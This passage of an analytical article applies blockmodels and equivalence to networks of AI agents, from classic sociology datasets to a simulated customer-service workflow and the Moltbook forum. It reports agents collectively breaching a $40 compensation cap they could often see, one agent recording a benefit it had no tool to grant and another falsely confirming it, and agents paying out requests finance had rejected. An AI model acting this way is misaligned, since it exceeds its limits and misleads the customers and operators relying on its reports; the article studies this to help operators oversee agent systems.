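Peixoto's nested version may help with this. It treats the classes as nodes and the counts between them as ties, fits another block model to that smaller network, and repeats until one class remains. An upper level could bring the separate worker classes together. The nested version also corrects the ordinary penalty's tendency to find too few classes. In a network made of 64 separate groups of ten fully connected nodes, the model with the ordinary penalty merged the groups in pairs and found 32 classes, while the nested version found all 64. The maximum number of classes detectable with the ordinary penalty grows only with the square root of the number of nodes, which is a serious limit for a system with many small teams.

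The penalty prevents false discoveries. In a network of American college football teams linked by the games they played, Peixoto found ten classes, which closely matched the teams' conferences. When the ties were randomly reshuffled, the same method found only one class. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best division quickly, but Peixoto's software, which searches by moving nodes between classes, has handled networks with 10 to 100 million ties.

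The three-class model of the nine-agent tree is short, but it can't represent the important rule that every worker has exactly one lead. In the model, each lead delegates to each worker with probability 1/3, independently of the others. A given worker therefore has exactly one lead with probability 4/9, and the chance that all five do is under 2%. Designed systems probably contain many rules of this kind.

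### How hubs hide factions

The anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded friendships among the 34 members of a US university karate club during a dispute between its administrator and its instructor, after which the club split in two. In *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, Karrer and Newman (2010) fitted an SBM with two classes to this network. It separated the few members with many friends from the rest, and missed the factions. They also fitted an SBM to the links between 1,222 blogs about US politics. One class held the heavily linked blogs and the other held the rest, regardless of party.

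This happens because members of a class are exchangeable and so have the same expected number of ties. The model can't easily put a popular instructor in the same class as a follower with two friends, even if both are on the same side. Karrer and Newman therefore gave each node *i* its own activity parameter, θ_i, and set the expected number of ties between nodes *i* and *j*, in classes *r* and *s*, to

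θ_i θ_j ω_rs.

Here ω_rs describes how strongly the two classes are connected once the activity of their members has been taken into account. For a network without directions, the plain and corrected models score a division as follows, leaving out constants:

plain: Σ m_rs ln[m_rs / (n_r n_s)]

corrected: Σ m_rs ln[m_rs / (κ_r κ_s)]

The sums run over all pairs of classes, n_r is the number of nodes in class *r*, κ_r is the sum of their degrees, and m_rs counts ties within a class twice. The corrected formula differs only in replacing *n* with κ. The plain model scores a division higher if two classes have more ties than their sizes would predict, whereas the corrected model bases the prediction on their members' degrees.

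With the correction, the method recovered the karate club's two factions except for one member on the boundary. For the blogs, Karrer and Newman measured agreement with known political leanings on a scale from 0 for unrelated divisions to 1 for identical ones. The corrected model scored 0.72 and the plain one 0.0001. They also generated networks of 1,000 nodes with two known classes, in which some nodes were expected to have 10 ties and others 30. When half of the ties followed the classes and half were random, the corrected model scored above 0.7. The plain model did not detect the classes, even when its search started from the correct division.

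Networks of AI agents can have the same uneven degrees. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents decided whether to accept proposed connections, and a few became highly connected. A plain SBM with two or three classes would probably sort the agents by how many connections they had.

The two models differ less when the number of classes isn't fixed in advance. Peixoto fitted nested versions of both to the blogs, and both showed the party division at the top of the hierarchy. At the lowest level, the plain model used 42 classes and the degree-corrected model used 23. The corrected model also described the network in fewer bits (87,162 against 89,938), despite its extra parameters. Degree correction was therefore the better choice here, but much of the plain model's failure came from limiting it to two classes.

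The karate club is also a weaker success than it looks. When Peixoto used the corrected model to infer the number of classes, three accounts of the club remained plausible: one class with uneven degrees, a division into leaders and followers, and the two factions. The single class was the most probable, although divisions into two or more classes together had about half of the total probability. The friendships alone therefore do not establish that the club had factions.

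Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, question whether the eventual split should be treated as the right answer. Under the plain model, the best two-class division is between leaders and followers, and the division into factions is a separate one that fits slightly worse. If Zachary had recorded only who the club's four officers were, researchers might have concluded that the plain model worked and the corrected one failed. The split was also an imperfect record of loyalty. One member supported the president in the dispute but joined the instructor when the club split, because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

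An operator who compares classes with assigned roles faces the same difficulty. If the two disagree, the algorithm may have failed, the assigned roles may have little to do with who contacts whom, or the ties may reflect some other real feature of the system.

### When being a hub is the job

Karrer and Newman wanted to separate high-degree nodes from low-degree ones only if the split was still surprising once the degrees were known. This makes sense for friendships, since a popular person and a shy one can belong to the same faction. But in a system of agents, a large number of contacts may be what distinguishes a coordinator from a worker, and correcting for degree can remove that difference.

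Suppose that two coordinators exchange an average of 0.9 messages an hour, a coordinator and a worker 0.3, and two workers 0.1. The plain model can represent this with two classes. The corrected model needs only one, in which coordinators are three times as active as workers. The expected rate is then 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9 between two coordinators and 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 between a coordinator and a worker. Because one class fits these averages exactly, the corrected model gives no reason to separate the coordinators from the workers.

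This arrangement is a simple case of core-periphery structure, in which a well-connected core deals with everyone and the periphery deals mostly with the core. *Identification of core-periphery structure in networks* (2014) argues that for such networks the plain model's tendency to sort by degree, otherwise a flaw, "becomes a feature". Kojaku and Masuda (2017) disagree in *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network*. They argue that uneven degrees already account for a single core and periphery, so a core-periphery division adds something only when the network has at least one other group.

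Both can be right, because they answer different questions. Kojaku and Masuda ask whether a division adds information to a list of degrees. An operator who wants to know which agents coordinate the others may need only the list of degrees. A corrected model with one class does not show that all agents do the same job.

A degree-corrected model can still detect some hubs. Consider a dispatcher with ties to 20 workers who never contact one another. A one-class corrected model would predict between four and five ties among the workers based on their degrees. The absence of any such ties is evidence of two positions that the degrees don't explain. An operator can fit both the corrected and uncorrected models and compare their description lengths. The model with the shorter description accounts better for the ties, but its grouping is not necessarily more useful. If the two models give different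 classes, the difference identifies agents whose position consists mainly of being busy.

### Agents with more than one role

So far every node has had a single class, which fit the waverers in the monastery poorly. *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels* (Airoldi, Blei and colleagues, 2007) instead gives each node a set of proportions, such as 70% coder and 30% reviewer. For every ordered pair of nodes, the model draws the sender's class from the sender's proportions and the receiver's class from the receiver's. The probability of a tie then depends on those two classes, as in an ordinary SBM. If coders contact a certain tester with probability 0.8 and reviewers with probability 0.1, the agent in this example contacts the tester with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

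Airoldi and colleagues fitted the model to a single network that combined the monks' relations. Their selection criterion favoured three classes, and most monks each belonged almost entirely to a single class. Two of the three waverers had divided memberships, as Sampson's account would suggest, but the third, Amand, did not. When they analysed six relations separately, Amand's membership was divided on several, including influence and disesteem, though not on esteem or blame, so merging the relations had concealed the division. This is another reason for an operator to keep delegation, reporting and other kinds of message apart.

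They also allow for the rarity of contact in large networks, which leaves most pairs without a tie. A parameter sets what share of the missing ties to attribute to this rarity, so that a missing tie between two agents counts less as evidence about their classes.

A mixed membership model draws an agent's role separately for each partner, not for each task, so it only partly fits agents that change function with the task, as *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* describes. The model can separate an agent's two roles if the agent writes code for one partner and reviews code for another. But if it does both for the same partner, the roles merge, because the adjacency matrix has only one entry for that pair. To separate them, an operator would have to divide the log by task or use a model whose classes change over time.

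The extra flexibility often doesn't justify the added complexity either. Any network with overlapping classes can also be described with more classes and no overlap, for example by making "coder and reviewer" its own class. Peixoto reports that the versions without overlap give shorter descriptions of most real networks. An operator may also find it easier to act on a separate class of agents that do both jobs than on a list of percentages.

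Divided membership is different from uncertain membership. Holland and colleagues proposed calculating the probability that each node belongs to each class. An agent with a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes may have only one role, and the log may contain too little evidence to determine which. In that case, the agent's messages would be worth the operator's time to read.

### Classes too faint to detect

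Even with the correct model, an analyst may be unable to find a network's real classes because the ties contain too little information. *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011) showed that the change from detectable to undetectable classes is abrupt in large, sparse networks, where the average number of ties per node stays fixed as the network grows.

The simplest case has *N* nodes in *B* classes of equal size. Two nodes in the same class have a tie with probability p_in, and two in different classes with probability p_out. If nodes have *k* ties on average, an efficient algorithm can do better than guessing when the difference between the probabilities satisfies

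N(p_in − p_out) > B√k.

With two classes, this means the share of an agent's contacts inside its own class must exceed ½ + 1/(2√k). If agents have four contacts on average, more than 75% must be in the same class. The threshold falls to 62.5% with 16 contacts and 55% with 100. If agents have four contacts each and 70% of them are within their own class, the classes are real, but no method can detect them from the ties. Adding more agents does not help, because each one adds only a few ties and its class is also unknown.

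The calculation assumes that the analyst already knows the number of classes and the two probabilities, so a real operator can't do better in this simple setting. But it applies to classes whose members have the same average number of ties. If coordinators have far more contacts than workers, the number of contacts alone gives some indication of who is who. Real networks also contain more closed circles of contacts than the model generates, so the exact percentages are only a guide.

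With five or more classes, the limit is partly computing time. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) explains that the ties can then contain enough information to recover the classes below the threshold, but no known algorithm does so in a practical time. But according to *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities (II)* (2025), efficient recovery becomes possible below the usual threshold once there are more classes than the square root of the number of nodes. A system of 10,000 agents in more than 100 small teams would be in this range, though these results describe networks as they grow without limit.

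An operator has some ways around the problem. A longer log may record more contacts for each agent, which helps if the agents keep their roles throughout. Independent runs of the same system also add evidence if each agent stays in the same class. The easiest option may be to find out directly what a few agents do. *Statistical Mechanics of Semi-Supervised Clustering in Sparse Graphs* (2011) studied two classes and found that the sharp threshold disappears if the analyst knows the correct class of any fixed fraction of the nodes, however small. Any difference between the probabilities then gives some information about the remaining nodes, although the improvement over guessing may be slight when the probabilities are close and few nodes are known.

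## Customer-service agents with a shared payment limit: a designed workflow

The monks and the karate club members chose their own contacts, but in many systems of AI agents a designer decides in advance who may contact whom. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five simulated company workflows to study how agents that each stay within their own limits can still break a rule together. In one workflow, customer-service agents hand out compensation. This workflow is small enough to draw by hand and contains an obvious group of similar agents, so it provides a simple check of whether an operator can learn anything useful from positions.

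### Five agents and one customer

In each run, one simulated customer opens five tickets over twelve days. A fixed plan assigns each ticket to a different agent: support, retention, billing, service recovery or escalation. Each of these agents can pay the customer once, up to $20, without approval. A sixth agent, finance, reviews larger requests and rejects them by default. All six run on the same base model but have their own instructions, targets, memory and tools. A separate model plays the customer, who seeks money from each agent and does not mention earlier payments.

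Company policy caps compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces the cap, which appears in a handbook the agents have to search for. They can look up earlier payments, but this takes six simulated minutes, and the targets for closing a ticket are six to ten minutes. Paying the customer also raises the satisfaction score, which is a named target for two of the five agents.

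Ma and colleagues ran the workflow 60 times with ten base models. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 runs, and in 47 of these at least two agents had paid and no single payment was above $20. Ignorance of earlier payments explains only some of the breaches, because in about 69% of the 48 runs the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see the earlier total, though only one agent explicitly acknowledged the cap.

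### Are the five agents equivalent?

Ma and colleagues describe the workflow in words, from which we can draw a network of seven nodes: the customer, the five service agents and finance. The customer contacts each service agent and gets a reply. Each service agent can ask finance for approval and get a decision. For support and billing, this gives

out(support) = out(billing) = {customer, finance},

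and their incoming ties match too. By permitted messages, then, all five are structurally equivalent. Service agents can also hand cases to one another. If any of them may do this with any other, they remain equivalent under the relaxed version of the rule, because swapping two of them leaves the network unchanged.

The messages in an actual run may differ. An agent that pays $15 doesn't need to contact finance, so it lacks a tie that an agent requesting $30 would have. A finance review takes eight minutes, which uses up the whole time target for every ticket except retention's. The retention agent can therefore request a review more easily, and might do so more often over many runs. An operator would have to check this before treating the five as stochastically equivalent.

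The classes also depend on what counts as a tie. If the operator draws a tie from each agent to the one that handles the next ticket, the five agents form a directed path. Lerner points out that the only regular division of such a path puts every node in its own class. This tie would be a poor choice because agents that handle consecutive tickets may never have communicated. When Ma and colleagues imported 100 logs from seven other agent frameworks, every log had at least one step without a named recipient, but they refused to infer a tie merely because one agent spoke after another.

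Tools can also be nodes, with a tie from each agent to every tool it can use. All five agents can pay credits, but their other tools differ. In one run, an agent handling retention had no tool for changing accounts but recorded that it had granted priority support and a fixed price. The service recovery agent then told the customer that priority support was in place, although the account showed no such change. Grouping the agents by messages alone would not have revealed that the retention agent lacked a tool for changing accounts.

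The five agents are equivalent again when grouped by authority to pay, since they have the same limit and the same reviewer. But authority is different from assignment. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) considers systems where, for example, several incident-response agents share one ticket queue and an agent may have permission to act on another's work. Grouping such agents by permissions would put them in one class, while grouping them by assignments would separate them.

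| Basis for comparison | Are the five service agents equivalent? |
|---|---|
| Permitted messages | Yes, if any of them can hand a case to any other |
| Order of the tickets | No, each is in its own class |
| Tools | For paying credits, but not for every task |
| Authority to pay | Yes |
| Assigned tickets | No |

### A limit for the whole position

In the case that Ma and colleagues traced most closely, four agents each paid the same customer a permitted amount, but the total came to $54.99, above the $40 cap. An auditing agent examined the record and found that nothing at the point of payment added up what different agents had paid. Another agent changed the shared payment function so that it checks the customer's total for the quarter before releasing any credit, and a third reviewed the change. After the change, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap.

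The fresh runs all used the base model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in two of its six original runs, so they should be compared with that rate rather than the 78% breach rate across all models. Even if the model's true rate was one in three, 20 runs without a breach would happen by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. But a payment function that refuses excess payments should prevent breaches almost by definition, so the test mainly shows that the change worked as intended and that the agents didn't get around it.

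Telling agents the total would probably have been less effective. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a joint limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team never exceeded the limit. Five trials per version is very few, but the result agrees with the compensation runs in which agents saw the earlier total and paid anyway.

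A customer looking for money can treat the five service agents as substitutes. If billing refuses, service recovery can still pay. The agents' ties put them in the same position, though their titles suggest five separate functions. An operator who sees this has reason to ask whether any limit on one agent should cover all five.

A community detection method could easily miss the connection between agents that pay the same customer, because those agents don't have to communicate with one another. In this simulation, they had little ability to coordinate by message because a filter blocked handoffs and approval requests that mentioned past compensation. Their payments affected one another only through the shared ledger.

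The repaired workflow shows that a joint spending limit may not be enough. In several fresh runs, finance rejected a request and another service agent then granted it under its own authority. The total stayed below $40, but the rejection had no effect. Service agents that can substitute for one another therefore also need a shared record of the requests finance has rejected.

Structural equivalence suits this purpose better than regular equivalence. If five other agents served a second customer, regular equivalence could put all ten in one class. But the cap applies to each customer, so each group of five needs its own limit. Structural equivalence was too strict to help with comparing teams, but that strictness is useful here because the risk comes from agents dealing with the same customer.

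Heng mentions another way to protect a shared budget: dividing it into quotas. With five agents, each could pay at most $8. In the simulation, however, the satisfaction score rises only when a payment reaches a threshold of $10 to $15, depending on the problem, so no agent could raise the score even if the other four paid nothing. A shared running total allows two or three useful payments under the same cap.

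### What positions add when roles are written down

In this workflow, an operator could have found the five agents faster by searching the list of permissions for every agent that can pay a customer. Agents don't need to be equivalent to share a spending limit, because the relation "pays" matters more for the limit than the full pattern of ties. The planner, executor and verifier in Heng's team had different jobs but drew on the same budget. A marketing agent that sends vouchers to the customer should also count towards a compensation cap, although its other contacts would put it in a different position.

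Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. This gives an operator a reason to examine groups of agents, but not a way to choose the groups. Positions can suggest groups when the permissions list is missing or out of date, or when agents from different suppliers have titles that are hard to compare. They can also show where the observed ties don't match the written roles.

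Such a disagreement may come from an error in the log. In one run, the escalation agent handed a case to billing but then wrote the final reply and closed the ticket itself. The log listed billing as the sender of the reply, and the system attributed the outcome to billing. If this happened often, billing would appear to have ties that belonged to escalation.

### Ties set by a designer and ties chosen by an agent

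The five service agents all deal with the customer because the contact plan requires it. These ties would appear in the log whatever the agents decided about compensation, so grouping the agents by these ties recovers the designer's plan. We learn more about the agents' behaviour from their ties to finance, because each agent chooses whether to ask finance.

Another workflow that Ma and colleagues built gives an agent more choice. An orchestrator asks a legal, a commercial and a general reviewer how well each could check a contract, then chooses one. The three reviewers have the same ties while bidding, but they aren't substitutes, because only the legal reviewer can open the company policies needed to judge the most important clause. In 240 runs, the orchestrator chose the general reviewer 57.1% of the time and the legal reviewer 37.9%. The legal reviewer caught the problem in 84.1% of its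 reviews, compared with 35.4% for the general one.

The orchestrator's choices distinguish the reviewers, but they also depend on its instructions. In the standard version, it bypassed the legal reviewer in 23 of 30 runs. Without the tight deadline in its brief, it did so in 6 of 30, although the reviewers' tools and instructions had not changed. If an operator combined logs from busy and quiet periods, the estimated probability of a tie would describe neither period well. An operator can learn more about what agents do from the ties they choose, but has to know the conditions under which they chose them.

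### A graph as an index for auditors

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a graph of the interactions helps an auditor find failures. Their auditing agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, examined 100 recorded runs from all five workflows, 44 of which contained the failure that the workflow was built to study. In one version of the test, the auditor had a graph of agents, tools and documents, with notes on permissions, authority and the source of information. The second version used the same kind of graph without the notes, and the third used no graph. A separate model judged the findings without being told which version had produced them.

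| Version | Failures found | Mean input tokens | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated graph | 44 of 44 | 304,377 | 433.5 |
| Bare graph | 44 of 44 | 278,635 | 481.7 |
| No graph | 44 of 44 | 356,637 | 654.5 |

With the bare graph, the auditor used 21.9% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and took 26.4% less time than with no graph. It issued as many commands on average and wrote reports of about the same length, so the saving probably came from reading long parts of the record less often. The time figures are less reliable because the speed of a model service varies and the annotated audits ran about four weeks before the others.

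The experiment shows that a graph can be a useful index to the transcripts. It can't show whether a graph improves detection, because the auditor found every failure without one. It also doesn't show what an auditor could find from ties alone, because the auditor could read the full transcripts in all three versions. Ma and colleagues didn't compute equivalence classes. A direct test of positions would give auditors the classes, with and without the transcripts, and compare the failures found and the amount read.

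Such a test should not assume that one agent can represent its class. In a breach of the $40 cap, the support agent's payment would have looked acceptable to an auditor who read only that agent's messages, and so would the payment of every other agent in the position. The auditor would find the breach only by adding the payments together.

### When every request gets a reply

Workflow logs cause a problem for regular equivalence. In the nine-agent tree, merging tasks and replies into "sends messages to" put all the agents in one regular class. Lerner proves that a network with any ties has a single regular class only when every node has both incoming and outgoing ties, so one missing reply can change the result. The table gives the number of classes under each rule for several ways of recording the same system.

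| What the operator records | Structural | Automorphic | Coarsest regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delegates to" only | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| All messages, with every request answered | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| All messages, but G never replies | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| "Delegates to" and "reports to" separately, with every request answered | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Replies don't affect the two stricter rules here, because those rules depend on more than which classes appear among an agent's contacts. But regular equivalence goes from one class to five when a single reply is missing. G separates first because it sends nothing. C then separates because only C has a tie to G, and A separates because it has a tie to C. B and D are in contact with A but their workers are not, so the remaining agents split into leads and workers. Regular equivalence doesn't find the three levels of the hierarchy in either the complete log or the one with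 the missing reply.

When the operator keeps the relations separate and every request gets a reply, "reports to" is "delegates to" with the direction reversed, so it adds no distinctions. If G fails to reply, using both relations gives five classes, while "delegates to" alone still gives three. An operator looking for levels of delegation should therefore group agents by requests alone when replies are unreliable. To make this possible, the log must either label requests or include a thread identifier that shows which message started the exchange.

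The compensation workflow has the same problem. If all contacts run both ways, the customer, the service agents and finance fall into one regular class. If the operator keeps only requests for help or approval, the remaining ties run from the customer to the service agents and from the service agents to finance. This gives three classes, provided every service agent sends finance at least one request.

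Researchers have known about the difficulty for decades. Borgatti (1988), in *A comment on Doreian's regular equivalence in symmetric structures*, discussed a solution that the sociologist Patrick Doreian had proposed. In the manual page for *redist*, a program that computes regular equivalence, Butts warns that the largest regular classes are often uninformative for undirected networks and suggests supplying an initial division.

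The written roles are a natural choice for that division, but they make the result partly circular. If the operator starts with orchestrator, leads and workers, the program leaves these classes unchanged even when the log merges requests with replies. The unchanged classes are weak support for the written roles, because the same log is equally compatible with a single class. If the program split a class, the result would be more informative, because it would show that agents with the same written role deal with different kinds of contacts.

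### When one task produces many messages

Workflow logs also violate the stochastic block model's assumption that ties are independent once the classes are known. One customer complaint can trigger several logged messages, such as a request to finance, a decision and a reply to the customer.

Treating these messages as independent exaggerates the evidence for separate classes. Suppose lead B assigns each of eight tasks to worker E or F with equal probability, and E gets six. A split at least this uneven occurs 29% of the time, so it gives little reason to think that the workers have different roles. If each task produces five messages, the log contains 30 messages for E and 10 for F. Forty independent messages would split at least this unevenly only about 0.2% of the time, so counting them as independent would give strong evidence of a difference, even though B made only eight decisions.

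More runs don't necessarily add evidence about the structure. In a third workflow from Ma and colleagues, a discount request passes through six roles over two rounds, mostly along fixed routes, so 150 runs mostly repeat the same diagram. The optional ties are more informative because they vary between runs. In the 120 runs that did not require a status query to the approver, agents escalated to the approver 78 times.

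An operator can reduce the problem by counting each task once for each pair of agents, if the log identifies the task. To judge whether the classes are stable, the operator can resample whole tasks, or whole runs when the tasks in a run affect one another, and repeat the grouping. In the compensation workflow, the five tickets in a run share a customer and a payment history, so the operator would resample 60 runs rather than 300 tickets. Even 60 may be too many, because runs on the same base model tend to resemble one another. Ma and colleagues allow for this in their analysis by resampling all of a model's runs together, which leaves ten groups.

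## Moltbook: an open forum of AI agents

Ma and colleagues decided in advance which agents their simulated customer would contact, but nobody assigns contacts on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents publish posts in topic-based sub-forums, comment on one another's posts and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. The forum soon drew attention from investors, including Meta. The studies below use data from no later than March 2026, so their findings may not hold for the forum as it was in December.

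Agents on Moltbook don't choose their actions entirely on their own. Many reach the forum through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain that such an agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting. The forum's operators can change what thousands of agents do by editing a few files. On 8 February they limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0.

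### Two networks from the same forum

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments that 15,083 accounts wrote in the forum's first 12 days. They built two networks from these records. In one, a directed tie runs from a commenter to the author of the post. In the other, two agents are tied if both posted in the same sub-forum.

| | Comments | Shared sub-forums |
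|---|---|---|
| Agents | 14,067 | 10,191 |
| Ties | 109,032 | 31,995,740 |
| Share of possible ties present | 0.055% | 61.6% |
| Communities | 56 | 79 |
| Agents in the largest community | 1,791 | 7,291 |

To find communities in the second network, Price and colleagues kept only the strongest tenth of the ties. Even so, one community contains most of the agents, while no community in the comment network is close to that size. An operator would get very different groups from the same forum depending on which type of tie they counted.

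In the comment network, agents returned only about 1% of ties. To separate agents that comment from agents that attract comments, Price and colleagues gave each agent two scores. If w_ij is the number of comments from agent *i* to agent *j*, then

authority(*j*) = Σ_i w_ij hub(*i*) and hub(*i*) = Σ_j w_ij authority(*j*),

with both scores rescaled after each round until they settle. A high hub score goes to an agent that comments on strong authorities, and a high authority score to one that receives comments from strong hubs. The top 20 hubs and the top 20 authorities had no agent in common. The leading authority, Senator_Tommy, received comments from 288 agents and commented on the posts of only 12.

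This separation follows partly from the definitions, because an account that never comments has a hub score of zero and one that never posts cannot receive a tie. In this period 40.8% of accounts only posted, 32.4% only commented and 26.7% did both, so the scores largely reflect whether an agent posted or commented. There were exceptions among the top accounts, such as eudaemon_0, which received comments from 423 agents, more than any other account, and commented on posts by 401.

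The 1% figure also depends on leaving out replies to comments. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, counted a reply as a tie to the agent that wrote the comment, and found that agents returned 12.9% of ties. Under this rule, an author who answers a commenter creates a mutual tie, which Price and colleagues' records could not show. There were only 19,580 replies, against 496,921 comments, but that is enough to account for the mutual ties, because 12.9% of the network's 209,504 ties is about 13,500 mutual pairs. The two datasets differ in other ways, so replies may not explain the whole gap. In Li and colleagues' data, agents that received more ties also tended to send more, with a rank correlation of 0.42, which makes the division between commenters and authors look less sharp.

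In the customer-service workflow, regular equivalence put all the agents in one class because every contact got an answer. In the comment network, contacts often go unanswered, so regular equivalence would first separate agents that only send ties, agents that only receive them and agents that do both. It would probably then keep splitting these classes until most active agents were in classes of their own, as happened in the nine-agent tree after one stray message.

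### A core of 343 accounts

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, looked for a core in a larger comment network of about 39,900 accounts. For increasing values of *k*, they repeatedly removed accounts with fewer than *k* ties to those that remained. The highest value that left any accounts was 102, which left 343 accounts, or 0.9% of the total. Li and colleagues used the same procedure and found an innermost core of 140 agents, or 0.6% of their network.

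A core and a periphery can be read as a blockmodel with two classes, in which core members all have ties to one another and periphery members have none to one another. The Moltbook network matched this pattern with a score of about 0.11. That is a weak fit if 1 means a perfect match, as in the usual version of the measure, though Sodano and colleagues call it moderate. The procedure ensures only that each core member has ties to at least 102 of the 342 others in the core, and it doesn't require any two members to have the same contacts.

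The removal experiments suggest that busy accounts are of at least two kinds. Deleting the 1% of accounts that had commented on the most others shrank the largest connected group to 75% of its original size. Deleting the 1% that had received comments from the most others left it at 98%, about the same as deleting accounts at random. The prolific commenters probably matter more because they comment on many authors whom hardly anyone else comments on. A core defined only by the number of ties could easily mix the two kinds, so an operator should count incoming and outgoing ties separately.

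### Why a shared sub-forum makes its members look alike

The 32 million ties in the second network come from only 12,039 links that Price and colleagues recorded between agents and the sub-forums where they had posted, an average of 1.18 links per agent. A sub-forum with *k* members produces *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of agents, so one with 8,000 members would produce 31,996,000 pairs, almost exactly the total observed. Most of the ties do come from a single general sub-forum, m/general.

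An agent that posted only in m/general has ties to all the other agents that posted there and to no others. Any two such agents are therefore structurally equivalent under the relaxed version of the rule. Since 88.3% of agents posted in a single sub-forum, structural equivalence mostly reproduces the sub-forums' membership lists. Two agents in the same class may never have read each other's posts and may do different jobs.

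Converting groups into pairs also hides differences between agents that are visible in the membership lists. Suppose that agents 1 to 6 all post in a general sub-forum, and that 4, 5 and 6 also post in one about security. Every pair among the six has a tie, so all six look equivalent. Moltbook has a moderate tendency towards this kind of nesting, in which one agent's sub-forums are a subset of another's.

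Price and colleagues reduced the influence of m/general by giving each shared sub-forum a weight of 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is its number of members. In the example, agents 1 and 2 have a tie of weight 0.2, while agents 5 and 6 have one of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the security posters can be told apart from the others again. But the weights don't separate agents that post only in the general sub-forum, because it gives them all the same weight. When they instead dropped every sub-forum with more than 100 members, they found 99 tightly knit communities, but only 804 of the 10,191 agents remained.

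A shared sub-forum is also weak evidence of a shared interest. The m/general sub-forum held 63.4% of all posts, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute partly to Moltbook's instruction files, whose code examples named no other sub-forum. They also classified the posts in 863 sub-forums by topic and found that 92.5% of the sub-forums mixed nearly all 13 topics. The sub-forum named after chess had posts on other subjects but none on chess. Li and colleagues found more specialisation in the first week, when 73% of posts in the philosophy sub-forum were about consciousness and identity. The studies' different topic categories may explain some of this disagreement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the most common topic in the philosophy sub-forum was AI and technology, a category that could include an agent's reflections on being an AI.

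### Ties that join a whole group

A hypergraph avoids the conversion into pairs by treating a whole group as one tie. *Coalgebraic analysis of social systems* (Motamed, Otter and Roff, 2026) illustrates this with five authors and three papers. Authors *a*, *c* and *d* wrote one paper, *a* and *b* wrote another, and *b*, *c* and *e* wrote the third. In a network of pairs, *a*, *b* and *c* all have ties to one another, just as they would if the three had written a paper together, but the hypergraph has no tie that includes all three.

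Motamed and colleagues extend regular equivalence to ties of this kind. A group tie (*u*, *V*) has a source *u*, such as the author of a post, and a set *V* of other members, such as those who commented. Let *r*(*V*) be the set of classes found among the members of *V*. A division into classes is regular if any two agents *u* and *v* in the same class satisfy

{*r*(*V*) : (*u*, *V*) is a tie} = {*r*(*W*) : (*v*, *W*) is a tie}.

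Each side is now a set of sets, with one entry for each combination of classes that the agent brings together. Suppose coders and reviewers form two classes. One coordinator runs a single thread with both a coder and a reviewer, while another runs one thread with a coder and a separate thread with a reviewer. Both coordinators have ties to coders and reviewers, so ordinary regular equivalence could put them in the same class. The group version separates them because the first has {{coder, reviewer}} and the second has {{coder}, {reviewer}}. An operator might well care about this difference, since the reviewer can see what the coder writes only in the shared thread.

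The analyst still has to decide what counts as a group. If all of m/general is one group, the agents that post only there still have identical ties, so individual threads are a better choice. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) grouped the author and commenters of each Moltbook thread within one-hour windows. The groups averaged 9.9 members and overlapped less than the groups in any of the five human networks used for comparison. Agents that met in one thread therefore seldom met in another, which a list of sub-forum members doesn't show.

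Direction matters as much for groups as for pairs. If the analyst ignores who started each thread, every agent in a thread belongs to some group, and a single class containing all of them is regular. If the analyst keeps the direction, threads of ten agents allow so many combinations of classes that few authors would match exactly. A real forum would therefore need approximate equivalence, which Motamed and colleagues leave to future work.

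### What a block model could be expected to find

The seven Moltbook studies discussed here report communities, centrality scores and cores, but none reports a fitted blockmodel. Other studies may have fitted one to a network of AI agents. The expectations below are inferences from the published statistics.

In the comment network, the most active account commented on 3,473 others, while the average was about eight. A plain stochastic block model with a few classes would probably separate prolific commenters, popular authors and the many accounts with a handful of ties. These classes would largely repeat the division between hubs and authorities. A degree-corrected model for directed ties can give each agent one parameter for sending ties and another for receiving them. These parameters would absorb most of that division, and any remaining classes would reflect who comments on whom.

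The corrected model may still detect some structure in Moltbook. Hou and Ji (2026) rewired a Moltbook network at random in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, keeping each agent's numbers of incoming and outgoing ties. The real network was substantially more modular, meaning that its ties were more concentrated within communities. The results for small groups are harder to interpret, because clustering was higher than in the rewired networks, yet nearly every type of connected triple was rarer in a sample of 5,000 agents.

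Some of the remaining classes might reflect real differences in behaviour. In the network of shared sub-forums, Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, and such accounts might also comment on one another. Other classes might reflect only timing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a separate study of when accounts post, found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. If agents mostly comment on new posts in the feed, those active in the same hour will comment on the same authors. An operator could check for this by comparing the classes with their members' active hours.

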